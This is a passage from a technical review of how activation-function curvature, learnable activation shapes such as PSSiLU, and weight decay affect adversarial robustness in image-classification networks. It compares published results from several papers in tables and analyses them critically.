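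The sweep also weakens the case for using low curvature to make networks more robust. The least robust network, which could barely fit the training images, had the smallest gap, and the most robust network had the largest. Test accuracy rose by 3.7 points between factors of 0.5 and 1, but by only 1.7 points between 1 and 10. With early stopping, the network with factor 10 beat ReLU by 0.33 points in robust accuracy and 1.24 in clean accuracy.

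Singla and colleagues found the same link between curvature and the gap for LeakyReLU.

Yu and colleagues found a larger advantage for sharply curved functions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training that adds data augmentation. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.1% with ordinary SiLU, 51.4% with ReLU, and 54.8% with parametric SiLU at a curvature of 7. They attribute ordinary SiLU's weak result to its low curvature, which leaves the network too close to linear to learn complex patterns. In training without attacks, clean accuracy also fell when curvature was below about 4, which supports this explanation.

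### Network width and double descent

In double descent, test error falls, rises, then falls again as a network gets larger. Rice and colleagues found this pattern in adversarial training when they varied the width of Wide ResNets with ReLU. Robust overfitting occurred at every width, but the widest networks were the most robust. Making a network wider and training it for longer therefore had opposite effects on robustness, although both can be seen as increasing the network's complexity.

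Singla and colleagues repeated the width experiment with ReLU and SiLU. The robust test error of the ReLU networks again rose over a range of widths, while that of the SiLU networks kept falling. A SiLU network of width factor 4 matched a ReLU network of width factor 15. The steady fall in error is what one would expect if SiLU acts as a regularizer, because regularization can remove the rise in double descent, which usually occurs when a network is just large enough to fit its training data.

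SiLU had a lower final error than ReLU only in narrower networks, so Singla and colleagues concluded that low-curvature functions may not be useful for very wide networks. They compared only these two functions because training Wide ResNets takes a lot of compute. They also averaged the error over the last three epochs, so early stopping might have reduced ReLU's disadvantage at smaller widths.

### Networks with low curvature throughout

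In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to make the whole network as close to linear as possible without losing clean accuracy. They measured normalized curvature, the size of the input Hessian divided by the length of the input gradient. Doubling a network's output doubles both quantities and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the measure separates how much a function bends from how steep it is. Its values are not comparable with those of activation curvature.

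For a deep network, they proved an upper bound on curvature that is a sum of one term per layer. Each term depends on the layer's curvature and on how much that layer and the earlier ones can stretch their inputs. Low activation curvature is therefore not enough to keep the network's curvature low if the weights can grow to compensate, as in the two-layer formula. Their method limits both the curvature of the activation function and the stretching in the weight layers and batch normalization.

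The chosen activation function is softplus, but its ordinary form fails when the factor a is small. Its value at zero is ln(2)/a, which is about 6.9 for a = 0.1 and grows without limit as a approaches zero. Stacking layers makes this worse, because applying n softplus functions in a row to an input of zero gives ln(n + 1)/a, or about 29 for 17 functions with a = 0.1.

Centered softplus removes the problem by subtracting the value at zero:

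(1/a) · ln((1 + exp(ax))/2)

Subtracting a constant leaves the slope and the activation curvature unchanged but makes the function map zero to zero, so zero stays at zero even when many such functions are applied in sequence. As a approaches zero, the function becomes the straight line x/2, and as a grows, it becomes ReLU. Each activation layer learns its own factor a, and a penalty on the sum of these factors pushes the functions towards straight lines where this doesn't raise the training loss too much.

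Srinivas and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Their standard network used softplus with a factor of 1,000, which is almost identical to ReLU. They also tried penalizing the length of the input gradient, alone and together with the low-curvature design. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD for perturbations of Euclidean length 0.1 and 0.2, which are small compared with the Euclidean limit of about 0.5 that Rice and colleagues used.

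| Network | Normalized curvature | Gradient length | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 271 | 19.7 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature | 70 | 22.0 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 89 | 8.9 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 25 | 9.9 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 8.0 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The low-curvature design cut normalized curvature by almost three quarters without significantly reducing clean accuracy, but robust accuracy rose by only about two points. This may be because the gradient became slightly longer, as the gradient column shows. Under the lemma of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, lower curvature guarantees more robustness only if the gradient stays the same. The gradient penalty more than halved the gradient's length and raised robust accuracy by over 20 points at both perturbation sizes.

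Low curvature helped more once the gradient was short. Adding it to the gradient penalty gained 2.3 points at a perturbation length of 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.2. The larger gain at 0.2 fits the quadratic approximation, in which the gradient's effect grows in proportion to perturbation length and curvature's effect grows with the square of that length.

Centering may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. Ordinary softplus with weight decay also reached a normalized curvature of 70, with 38.0% robust accuracy at length 0.1. In a separate test of the components, centered softplus with its penalty reduced curvature to 57 without the additional limits on the weight layers, so those limits were not necessary for this network.

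Srinivas and colleagues also combined their method with adversarial training. Against a targeted version of PGD from AutoAttack, adversarial training alone reached 55.2% accuracy, and adding the low-curvature design and the gradient penalty raised this to 59.2%. Against the gradient-free Square Attack, both networks scored 66.9%. Because the design and the penalty were added together, the four-point gain cannot be credited to low curvature alone.

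How well a gradient penalty works can depend on the activation function. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained ResNet-50 networks with such a penalty on clean ImageNet images and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 30.0% with GELU and 30.6% with SiLU, but only 6.8% with ReLU. Reducing the penalty requires differentiating the input gradient, which involves the activation function's second derivative. For ReLU, this derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so the weight update does not reflect how switching a unit on or off would change the input gradient.

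This is an argument for a usable second derivative, not a small one. It also may not apply to weaker penalties, since the gradient penalty of Srinivas and colleagues worked with a softplus almost identical to ReLU. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same three ResNet-50 networks with PGD-3 instead of a gradient penalty, the activation function made much less difference. Robust accuracy was 31.6% with ReLU, 32.6% with GELU and 33.4% with SiLU.

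## The case for learning the activation's shape

Singla et al. and Yu et al. set the factor in parametric SiLU by hand and trained a new network for each value. In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) proposed learning it during training. Larger networks are usually more robust after adversarial training, and Dai et al. asked whether adding a few parameters to the activation function instead of the layers would also help.

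The outer step updates the shape parameter together with the weights. All units share the same value, so the method adds only one or two parameters to a network with millions. In parametric SiLU, x · sigmoid(ax), a unit's output changes with a at the rate x² · s · (1 − s), where s is sigmoid(ax). The gradient for a is the sum, over every unit in every layer, of this rate times the effect of the unit's output on the loss. Training therefore moves a towards values that lower the training loss, but these may not give the highest robust accuracy on new images.

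### The shape search on normally trained networks

Dai and colleagues first looked for features of an activation function worth adjusting. They chose six functions with one parameter each, all of which can match or closely approach ReLU. Two vary the output for negative inputs: PReLU, which is LeakyReLU with an adjustable slope, and PELU, which rescales the left-hand branch of ELU. Parametric SiLU and parametric softplus vary the bend near zero, and the other two vary the output for positive inputs.

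These networks were trained without attacks to separate the direct effect of the activation's shape from its effect on adversarial training. Such networks fail completely against strong attacks, so the tests used weak ones. One test searched for the smallest perturbation at which PGD-4 changed the label, and the other ran Square Attack with only 1,000 tries per image.

On CIFAR-10, networks withstood these attacks better when negative inputs produced positive outputs, although the benefit shrank when those outputs grew too steeply. High but finite curvature also helped. Robustness rose as parametric SiLU bent more sharply, then fell as the function approached ReLU. Robustness showed no consistent trend with the function's behaviour on positive inputs. Dai and colleagues found similar patterns on CIFAR-100, but not on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

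Only one of the two findings held up in adversarial training. For the 2022 version of the paper, Dai and colleagues repeated the search with adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks and AutoAttack. Robust accuracy with PReLU and PELU ranged from about 44% to 48% and was highest when negative inputs gave zero, as in ReLU. High finite curvature still helped. The best settings of parametric SiLU and parametric softplus exceeded 49%, compared with about 48% for ReLU, 47.5% for SiLU and 44% for ordinary softplus.

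### How PSSiLU works

The 2021 version combined both properties in a new function, PSSiLU (parametric shifted SiLU):

x · (sigmoid(ax) − b) / (1 − b), with a > 0 and 0 ≤ b < 1

For large positive inputs, the sigmoid is close to 1 and PSSiLU returns about x, whatever b is. For large negative inputs, the sigmoid is close to 0 and PSSiLU returns about −bx/(1 − b), which is positive. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, an input of −10 gives about 4.3. Increasing either a or b makes the function bend more tightly near zero, because its activation curvature is a/(2(1 − b)). When b is 0, PSSiLU is parametric SiLU.

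Small changes in b greatly alter the function's shape. At b = 0.5 the function is symmetric around zero and resembles the absolute value of x, and as b approaches 1 the division makes it grow without limit. Dai and colleagues also thought a second parameter would make overfitting easier, so they added a penalty of 10 · |b| to the loss and capped the size of the gradient for b. In their tests on ResNet-18, even a penalty of 0.1 · |b| raised robust accuracy considerably, and 10 · |b| gave the best result.

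### Accuracy with and without generated images

Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10, a 28-layer ResNet with layers ten times the usual width, using PGD-10 for 200 epochs. They trained some networks on CIFAR-10 alone and others on CIFAR-10 plus six million images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 0.031, just below 8/255. The 2022 version of the paper changed the results for training without extra data but kept the results shown here for training with generated images.

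| Network | Function | CIFAR-10 only, 2021 version | CIFAR-10 only, 2022 version | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ReLU | 44.58% | 48.46% | 53.67% |
| ResNet-18 | SiLU | 46.78% | 47.41% | 54.07% |
| ResNet-18 | Parametric softplus | 44.48% | 49.28% | 56.78% |
| ResNet-18 | Parametric SiLU | 45.45% | 49.64% | 55.20% |
| ResNet-18 | PSSiLU | 44.70% | 49.27% | 58.21% |
| WRN-28-10 | ReLU | 45.98% | 51.95% | 59.27% |
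| WRN-28-10 | SiLU | 47.51% | 48.39% | 55.10% |
| WRN-28-10 | Parametric softplus | 46.68% | 52.74% | 60.94% |
| WRN-28-10 | Parametric SiLU | 47.03% | 51.92% | 60.37% |
| WRN-28-10 | PSSiLU | 48.26% | 51.47% | 61.96% |

With generated images, PSSiLU beat ReLU by 4.5 points on ResNet-18 and 2.7 on WRN-28-10. The ResNet-18 with PSSiLU came within 1.1 points of the WRN-28-10 with ReLU, which has about 25 million more parameters. Dai and colleagues reported that their best network led its category on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. The leaderboard lists the network's robust accuracy as 61.55%, slightly below the paper's figure, and now ranks it 26th.

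Without extra data, the evidence is much weaker. In the 2021 version, PSSiLU beat ReLU by 2.3 points on WRN-28-10. In the 2022 version it was half a point behind, because ReLU's robust accuracy had risen by six points, more than any activation function's lead over ReLU in the 2021 version. (The 2022 text still gives the old lead of 2.28 points, which contradicts its own table.) The paper doesn't explain the change, but the 2021 version lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, while the new shape search cut it in two steps, so a different schedule may be responsible.

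### Do learnable shapes overfit?

In the 2021 results, most learnable functions did worse than their fixed counterparts without extra data and better with it. On ResNet-18, parametric SiLU scored 1.3 points lower than SiLU without the generated images and 1.1 points higher with them. On WRN-28-10, it went from 0.5 points behind to 5.3 points ahead. The learnable functions also reached higher robust accuracy on the training images. Dai and colleagues concluded that the extra parameters let a network fit its training data more closely, but that the network needs more data for this closer fit to make it robust on new images.

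However, the single parameter a can hardly memorize 50,000 images, and it doesn't add much to what the network can compute, since the scales learned in batch normalization can already make SiLU bend more sharply. Curvature better explains the overfitting. In the 2022 version, training moved a to 9.4 on ResNet-18 and 10.9 on WRN-28-10, which gives curvatures of 4.7 and 5.5, roughly ten times that of SiLU. In experiments by Singla and colleagues, curvatures this high let networks fit their training images much more closely, so a network that learns its activation's shape seems to lose the regularizing effect of low curvature.

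The revised figures support this explanation, but more data may not be the only remedy. Between the two versions, SiLU gained less than one point on either network, while ReLU, parametric SiLU and parametric softplus gained between 3.9 and 6.1. The functions that bend most sharply gained most, as we would expect if the new training settings reduced overfitting. In the revised version, parametric SiLU beat SiLU without extra data, by 2.2 points on ResNet-18 and 3.5 on WRN-28-10.

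A more serious objection is that training can produce a poor shape. PReLU includes ReLU as a special case, and ReLU was the best setting in the 2022 search. Yet training moved the slope for negative inputs to about −0.4, and the resulting WRN-28-10 was 3.4 points less robust than the ReLU network. For parametric SiLU, the best fixed factor was about 5, but training settled near 10. This reduced robustness only slightly, and learning the factor still avoided a sweep over fixed values.

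### Why SiLU fell behind ReLU

In the 2021 version, SiLU beat ReLU by 1.5 points on WRN-28-10 without extra data but trailed it by 4.2 points with the generated images. The other experiments in that version show the same tendency. The table gives SiLU's lead over ReLU in percentage points.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | +2.2 | +0.4 |
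| ResNet-18, TRADES | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| VGG-16, PGD | +1.6 | −0.3 |
| WRN-28-10, PGD | +1.5 | −4.2 |
| WRN-28-10, PGD with a Euclidean limit | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The generated images helped ReLU more than SiLU in all five cases. One would expect this if SiLU's low curvature acts as a regularizer, because a network with plenty of data benefits less from regularization but still fits the data less closely because of it. On WRN-28-10, the images added 13.3 points for ReLU, 7.6 for SiLU and only 4.7 for ordinary softplus, whose curvature is half of SiLU's. Parametric SiLU also gained 13.3 points and finished above ReLU, so smoothness itself did not limit the gain. Curvature doesn't explain every result, however, since ELU has twice the curvature of SiLU but gained only 4.9 points.

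When Dai and colleagues added 500,000 real photographs from TinyImages, SiLU fell 0.7 points behind ReLU on WRN-28-10, but its lead on VGG-16 grew to 2.2 points.

The reversal may be due in large part to a weak ReLU baseline. With the 2022 figures, ReLU already leads SiLU by 3.6 points on WRN-28-10 without extra data, so the generated images barely change the comparison. On ResNet-18, the order flips the other way, with SiLU going from 1.1 points behind ReLU to 0.4 points ahead. These comparisons are imperfect because the results with generated images come from the first version and the training settings may differ.

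### The second parameter that stayed at zero

PSSiLU's success is odd because b, the parameter that distinguishes it from parametric SiLU, ended at zero in all 11 networks whose learned shapes Dai and colleagues plotted in the 2021 version. With b at zero, the two functions are identical, yet with generated images PSSiLU scored 3.0 points higher on ResNet-18 and 1.6 higher on WRN-28-10. Dai and colleagues suggested that the additional parameter helps training reach a better solution even if the final function doesn't need it.

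The final value of b in PSSiLU is weak evidence about which shape is best, because b probably stayed close to zero throughout training. PSSiLU started in the shape of SiLU, with b at zero, and the loss included a penalty of 10 · |b|. With that penalty, b moves away from zero only if doing so lowers the rest of the loss by more than 10 per unit of b.

Chance is a simpler explanation. The 2021 version allows 14 comparisons between PSSiLU and parametric SiLU across different networks, datasets and training methods. PSSiLU did better in four, worse in nine and the same in one. The differences ranged from −2.3 to +3.0 points and averaged almost exactly zero. If the two functions are effectively the same, that range roughly shows how much results vary between training runs, and many of the reported gains over ReLU fall within it.

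Dai and colleagues did not report the repeated runs needed to tell whether differences between their adversarially trained networks were due to chance. Their search on normally trained ResNet-18 networks used three trials per setting, but each adversarially trained network in the 2021 version came from a single run, all with the same random seed. Sharing a seed doesn't remove chance, because runs with even slightly different activation functions soon diverge. They also chose each checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test images, which makes the reported accuracies somewhat too high. The main tables in the 2022 version again give one value per network.

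### Activation functions proposed in 2025 and 2026

Two later proposals report AutoAttack results, but neither compares its function with a ReLU network whose training recipe had been tuned.

In *RCR-AF*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested parametric softplus with its input clipped to a range that narrows as the parameter *a* grows. Their best ResNet-18, with *a* = 36, reached 51.96% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.82% for ReLU. At that value of *a*, the input is clipped to about ±1.85. Above the upper limit, the output stops rising and the slope drops from almost 1 to 0, so the clipped function isn't smooth, although they describe it as smooth. The comparison also gave RCR-AF an advantage, because its result is the best from a sweep of *a* between 5 and 50, while the ReLU result is the best of three runs.

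Three of the same researchers continued this work in 2026 with a family that contains parametric softplus, parametric SiLU and a third function. Each function after the first is the slope of the previous one multiplied by x. With the curvature set to 7, Yu and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 54.6%, 54.8% and 54.5%, so the choice of function hardly mattered once the curvature was equal. Dai and colleagues' parametric SiLU and parametric softplus networks had learned curvatures between 4.7 and 9.9, within the range of 4 to 10 that performed best in the 2026 sweep.

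The advantage over ReLU is less certain. Yu and colleagues trained networks with up to 50 settings for each function, using the original recipe for the DAJAT training method throughout. Their ReLU network scored 51.4%, but RobustBench lists the ResNet-18 from the paper that introduced DAJAT at 52.5%. Against that network, the gain shrinks from 3.4 points to 2.3.

Other recent work relies on weaker tests. *dynActivation* (2026) lets each layer adjust its own activation function and reports that accuracy fell 7.4 points less than with ReLU under FGSM, an attack that takes a single step from the unaltered image. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared ReLU with ten existing alternatives in adversarial training. A variant of ELU did better than ReLU against PGD with many steps, but the paper did not test against AutoAttack.

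Kolmogorov-Arnold networks take learnable shapes furthest by learning a separate function for every connection. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, tested several of them with FGSM, PGD and a third attack that searches for small perturbations. They compared these networks only with one another, so their results don't show whether learning the functions works better than using ReLU. Of the earlier comparisons they review, some favored Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and others favored conventional networks.

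## The case that the training recipe decides the result

Some researchers think that shifts like the six-point rise in Dai and colleagues' ReLU baseline are normal. They believe that weight decay, training length and loss affect results much more than the choice of activation function does, and that these settings also determine which activation function performs best.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) supplied much of the early evidence in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They compared the settings used by 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found little agreement. Four methods used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images. Benchmarks often rank methods by their released networks, so a method can rank higher because of its training settings.

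### Changing one setting at a time

Pang and colleagues started from a default recipe of PGD-10 training for 110 epochs with ReLU. Weight decay was 0.0005, and the learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 105. They changed individual settings and reported results from the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for some of their runs on WRN-34-10, a 34-layer Wide ResNet.

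| Change to the default recipe | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.07% | 52.19% | |
| weight decay of 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% | −3.5 |
| weight decay of 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% | −5.8 |
| Adam as the optimizer | 81.00% | 46.52% | −5.7 |
| weaker attacks early in training | 88.29% | 50.19% | −2.0 |
| learning rate raised gradually over 10 epochs | 86.35% | 51.96% | −0.2 |
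| label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.09% | 53.00% | +0.8 |
| softplus instead of ReLU | 86.60% | 52.70% | +0.5 |

Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added 5.8 points, about eleven times as much as softplus did. Even label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the true label, added more than softplus. Under PGD-10, the softplus network scored slightly lower than the ReLU network (56.4% against 56.6%). On WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide, the higher weight decay added 5.7 points, while softplus added 0.4 and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

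Clean accuracy stays within 0.3 points across the three weight decay values, so anyone who chose the value by clean accuracy could lose several points of robust accuracy without noticing.

Robust overfitting explains part of the effect of weight decay. Networks with low weight decay learned faster at first but began to overfit earlier. However, when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate just before overfitting set in, at epochs 40 and 45 for the two lower values, the network with a weight decay of 0.0005 was still more robust. The effect is smaller in short training. In 15 epochs of training with the single-step method of Wong and colleagues, raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added only 1.1 points.

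Weight decay also interacts with the learning rate, as Summers and Dinneen (2019) explain in *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization*. Batch normalization cancels the overall size of the weights before it, so shrinking those weights doesn't change the network's output, but it does make each update proportionally larger. Without weight decay, the weights grow and learning slows. The best weight decay for one learning-rate schedule may therefore be wrong for another.

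Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, searched a wider range of values. They trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-7 for 200 epochs and got the best result with a weight decay of 0.00089. Lower values led to robust overfitting, and much higher ones kept the network from fitting the training images. They then let the weight decay change at every update:

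λₜ = λ₀ · ‖∇w‖ / ‖w‖

Here w is the vector of weights, ∇w is the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights, and λ₀ is a constant. This keeps the size of the weight decay term proportional to the size of the loss gradient. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 45.2% with the best fixed weight decay to 50.0%, a larger gain than Dai and colleagues reported for PSSiLU over ReLU on either of their main networks.

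Even with a tuned weight decay, Ghiasi and colleagues' baseline was seven points below Pang and colleagues' ReLU network. The six-layer difference in depth is unlikely to explain that gap. A likelier cause is the cosine learning rate schedule that Ghiasi and colleagues used. Dai and colleagues' first ReLU baseline, also trained with a cosine schedule, was similarly low at 46.0%, while their later one reached 52.0%, close to Pang and colleagues' result. The papers differ in other ways too, so the cause is not certain.

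### Softplus and ReLU under the same recipe

Pang and colleagues compared eight activation functions on ResNet-18, using the shape settings that Xie and colleagues recommended for ImageNet. CELU and SELU are variants of ELU, and tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-10, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Function | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
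|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.0005 | 82.80% | 54.30% |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | 82.52% | 53.58% |
| LeakyReLU | 0.0005 | 82.11% | 53.25% |
| GELU | 0.0005 | 80.42% | 52.21% |
| ELU | 0.00005 | 82.17% | 52.08% |
| CELU | 0.00005 | 81.37% | 51.37% |
| SELU | 0.00005 | 78.88% | 49.53% |
| Tanh | 0.00005 | 80.13% | 49.12% |

Pang and colleagues concluded that smoothness helps ResNet-18, but only their softplus result supports this. GELU is just as smooth but was 1.4 points less robust than ReLU.

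The last four functions were trained with a tenth of the usual weight decay because they did much worse with the usual value. Their results therefore reflect both the function and the weight decay, and a value between the two might have suited them better. Pang and colleagues also concluded from these results that functions that never return negative values work better on CIFAR-10, but the same problem weakens that conclusion.

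With the TRADES loss, the benefit of softplus depended on network size. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for networks trained with a weight decay of 0.0005.

| Network | Perturbation limit | ReLU | Softplus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 49.06% | 50.51% | +1.45 |
| WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 53.80% | 53.88% | +0.08 |
| WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | 54.39% | 54.21% | −0.18 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | 54.64% | 54.20% | −0.44 |
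| WRN-34-20 | 0.031 | 54.42% | 54.32% | −0.10 |

Softplus also raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered that of the wider networks by between 0.7 and 1.5.

Pang and colleagues trained the WRN-34-10 with ReLU and TRADES five times, which gives an estimate of how much results vary by chance. At a limit of 0.031, the five runs averaged 54.28% with a standard deviation of 0.24. The ReLU result in the table is 0.36 points above that average, and the softplus result is only 0.08 points below it. Softplus's 0.44-point deficit is therefore weak evidence against it. The gain on ResNet-18 is much larger than this variation, so it is probably not due to chance if smaller networks vary by a similar amount.

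Weight decay again mattered more. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 2.3 points for a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES at 8/255. The retrained network beat every method then on the AutoAttack leaderboard that used no extra data, although TRADES was already more than a year old.

Pang and colleagues inferred that smooth functions help most when a network is too small for adversarial training. Singla and colleagues similarly found that SiLU beat ReLU only in narrower networks. But Qin and colleagues measured a gain of 2.9 points from softplus on a Wide ResNet with ordinary adversarial training, far more than the 0.5 points here. Pang and colleagues list the weight decay of that method as 0.0002. A ReLU network may overfit more at that value, so switching to softplus could improve it more. The two experiments also used different networks and attacks, so this is only a possible explanation.

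Pang and colleagues trained softplus networks with the weight decay that worked best for ReLU. The small gain from softplus on wide networks could therefore have been larger with a weight decay tuned for softplus.

### Choosing the weight decay for each function

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues suspected that earlier support for smooth functions came from small networks on CIFAR-10 and a single set of training settings. They chose the best weight decay for each of ReLU, SiLU, GELU and softplus from 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. Using those values, they then compared the functions across a range of network sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They repeated each experiment with different random seeds.

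The baseline recipe was 100 epochs of TRADES training in batches of 128 images. Under this recipe, the smooth functions did not beat ReLU in most cases, whatever the dataset or network size.

Huang and colleagues published the results as plots without exact values, so the differences given here are estimates from the axes. On CIFAR-10, all four functions at all network sizes fall within about four points of each other under a 40-step attack, and network size accounts for some of that range. The range is about two points on CIFAR-100 and about eight on Tiny-ImageNet, where the comparison leaves out softplus. Activation functions may therefore matter more on some datasets than on others.

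The choice of weight decay seems to matter more for smooth functions than for ReLU. Across the three values, the plotted accuracies span about five points for ReLU and about ten each for SiLU and softplus. The plots also include networks whose batch normalization was exempt from weight decay, an exemption that Huang and colleagues found crucial for the smooth functions.

Choosing from three weight decay values for each function is fairer than using one value for all of them, but it is a coarse search. The best fixed weight decay that Ghiasi and colleagues found was higher than all three. Huang and colleagues observed that the functions generally did better with higher values, so some may have done better still with a value above the upper limit. They also did not choose a separate learning rate or training length for each function.

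They then repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a longer recipe, and this time smooth functions, SiLU in particular, clearly improved on ReLU. The new recipe differed in several ways:

| Setting | Baseline recipe | Longer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 100 | 400 |
| Batch size | 128 | 512 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Learning-rate cuts | at epochs 75 and 90 | once, two thirds of the way through |
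| Weight averaging | no | yes |
| Attack step size in training | constant | large for five steps, then smaller |

Because all these settings changed together, the experiment can't show which of them helped SiLU, but it does show that the ranking of the functions can change while the dataset and attack limit stay the same. The result partly agrees with *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), in which Gowal, Qin and colleagues ranked SiLU first but still called ReLU a good choice.

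Despite the result for SiLU, Huang and colleagues used ReLU in their recommended network block. Rearranging the layers inside the block raised robust accuracy by about three points under the baseline recipe. Their largest network with the new block reached 61.1% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data.

### How weight decay can flatten SiLU

Batch normalization may explain why smooth functions are more sensitive to weight decay, because its learned scale can change the bend of SiLU but not that of ReLU. For a normalized input u, a positive scale γ and no learned shift, the two functions give

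ReLU(γu) = γ · ReLU(u)

SiLU(γu) = γ · u · sigmoid(γu)

Once the next layer absorbs the leading factor γ, ReLU is the same function at every scale, while SiLU becomes parametric SiLU with factor γ and a curvature of γ/2. A nonzero shift moves the bend sideways without changing its sharpness.

The table shows the effect on the slope for inputs one standard deviation above and below the mean.

| Function | Scale γ | Effective curvature | Slope at u = +1 | Slope at u = −1 |
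|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| SiLU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| SiLU | 3 | 1.5 | 1.09 | −0.09 |
| ReLU | any | undefined | 1 | 0 |

At a scale of 0.2, SiLU is close to the straight line u/2. A network of such units is nearly linear and can't represent complicated boundaries between classes. Enlarging the weights before batch normalization doesn't help, because batch normalization cancels the increase. Enlarging the weights after SiLU restores the size of the output but leaves the function nearly linear.

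Weight decay pushes the scale towards zero unless the recipe exempts it. The 100-epoch recipe starts with a learning rate of 0.1 and uses a momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each update into the next. With these settings in the usual implementation, a weight decay of 0.0005 would halve the scale about every 3.5 epochs if nothing counteracted it, and a weight decay of 0.0001 would halve it about every 18. When the bend helps reduce the loss, the loss gradient counteracts the decay, so a trained network's scale should settle above zero, but probably lower than it would without weight decay.

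ReLU doesn't have this problem because weight decay shrinks the scale and the shift by the same proportion, which only makes ReLU's output smaller. The exemption may still affect how quickly a ReLU network learns.

This explanation also fits most of the ResNet-18 results of Pang and colleagues, whose default settings list no exemption for batch normalization. ELU and tanh both needed a lower weight decay, and both are almost straight near zero, so a small scale would flatten them too. Softplus with factor 10, the version Xie and colleagues used, bends much more sharply. Even at a scale of 0.2, it would have an effective factor of 2 and a curvature of 0.5, the same as SiLU at a scale of 1. That could be why softplus did well at a weight decay of 0.0005 and GELU did not. SELU fits less well, because it also needed a lower weight decay even though its kink at zero remains at any scale.

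All this is inferred from the formulas, and none of these experiments tests it directly. Huang and colleagues compared networks with and without the exemption, which shows that the exemption matters but doesn't explain why. A direct test would measure the learned scales after training and check whether the exempt networks have more sharply bent activations and fit their training images better.

Singla and colleagues' experiments with parametric SiLU bear on the idea indirectly. The networks did not adjust their scales enough to cancel the effect of the factor. Weight decay may have prevented this, or the networks may have needed more training time.

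The other result comes from Summers and Dinneen, who studied weight decay on the scale in ordinary training. Applying the decay made a difference, but it didn't matter whether it pulled the scale towards 0 or 1. The formulas predict this for ReLU, the usual choice in ResNets, because ReLU has the same shape at either scale. Repeating the comparison with SiLU in adversarial training would test this explanation. If it is right, the two pulls should give different results, because a pull towards 1 would keep the curvature near 0.5 while a pull towards 0 would flatten the function.

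### Does a gain count if it needs the right settings?

Defenders of smooth functions reply that a gain still counts even if it requires suitable settings. Peng et al. (2023), in *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, recommend SiLU over ReLU and respond directly to Huang and colleagues. They call exempting batch normalization from weight decay ["the correct implementation"](#) and cite earlier research and widely used code in support.

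 On this view, a recipe that decays the scale is faulty, and a comparison under it puts smooth functions at an unfair disadvantage.

The exemption from weight decay adds no computation, but calling it "correct" is too strong. Summers and Dinneen found that weight decay on the scale and shift can help ResNets that are already overfitting, as adversarially trained networks often are. The reply also does not refute the main result of Huang and colleagues. They compared the functions under the best weight-decay settings they had found for each, and ReLU was still competitive in most cases under the 100-epoch recipe. Peng et al. summarize this result as if smooth functions failed to beat ReLU only when the exemption was missing.

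Peng et al. have better support in their own experiments. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a short single-step recipe and tested them with PGD-10 at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 30.6% with ReLU, 33.1% with GELU and 34.1% with SiLU, so SiLU doesn't always need hundreds of epochs to outperform ReLU. But they did not report tuning weight decay separately for ReLU or use AutoAttack for this comparison.

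The defenders' argument is sound as practical advice. ReLU also depends on its training settings, losing 5.8 points at low weight decay, and researchers developed most existing recipes with ReLU networks. Someone who can train for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 has good reason to choose SiLU, but keeping ReLU gives up little if training is limited to 100 epochs.

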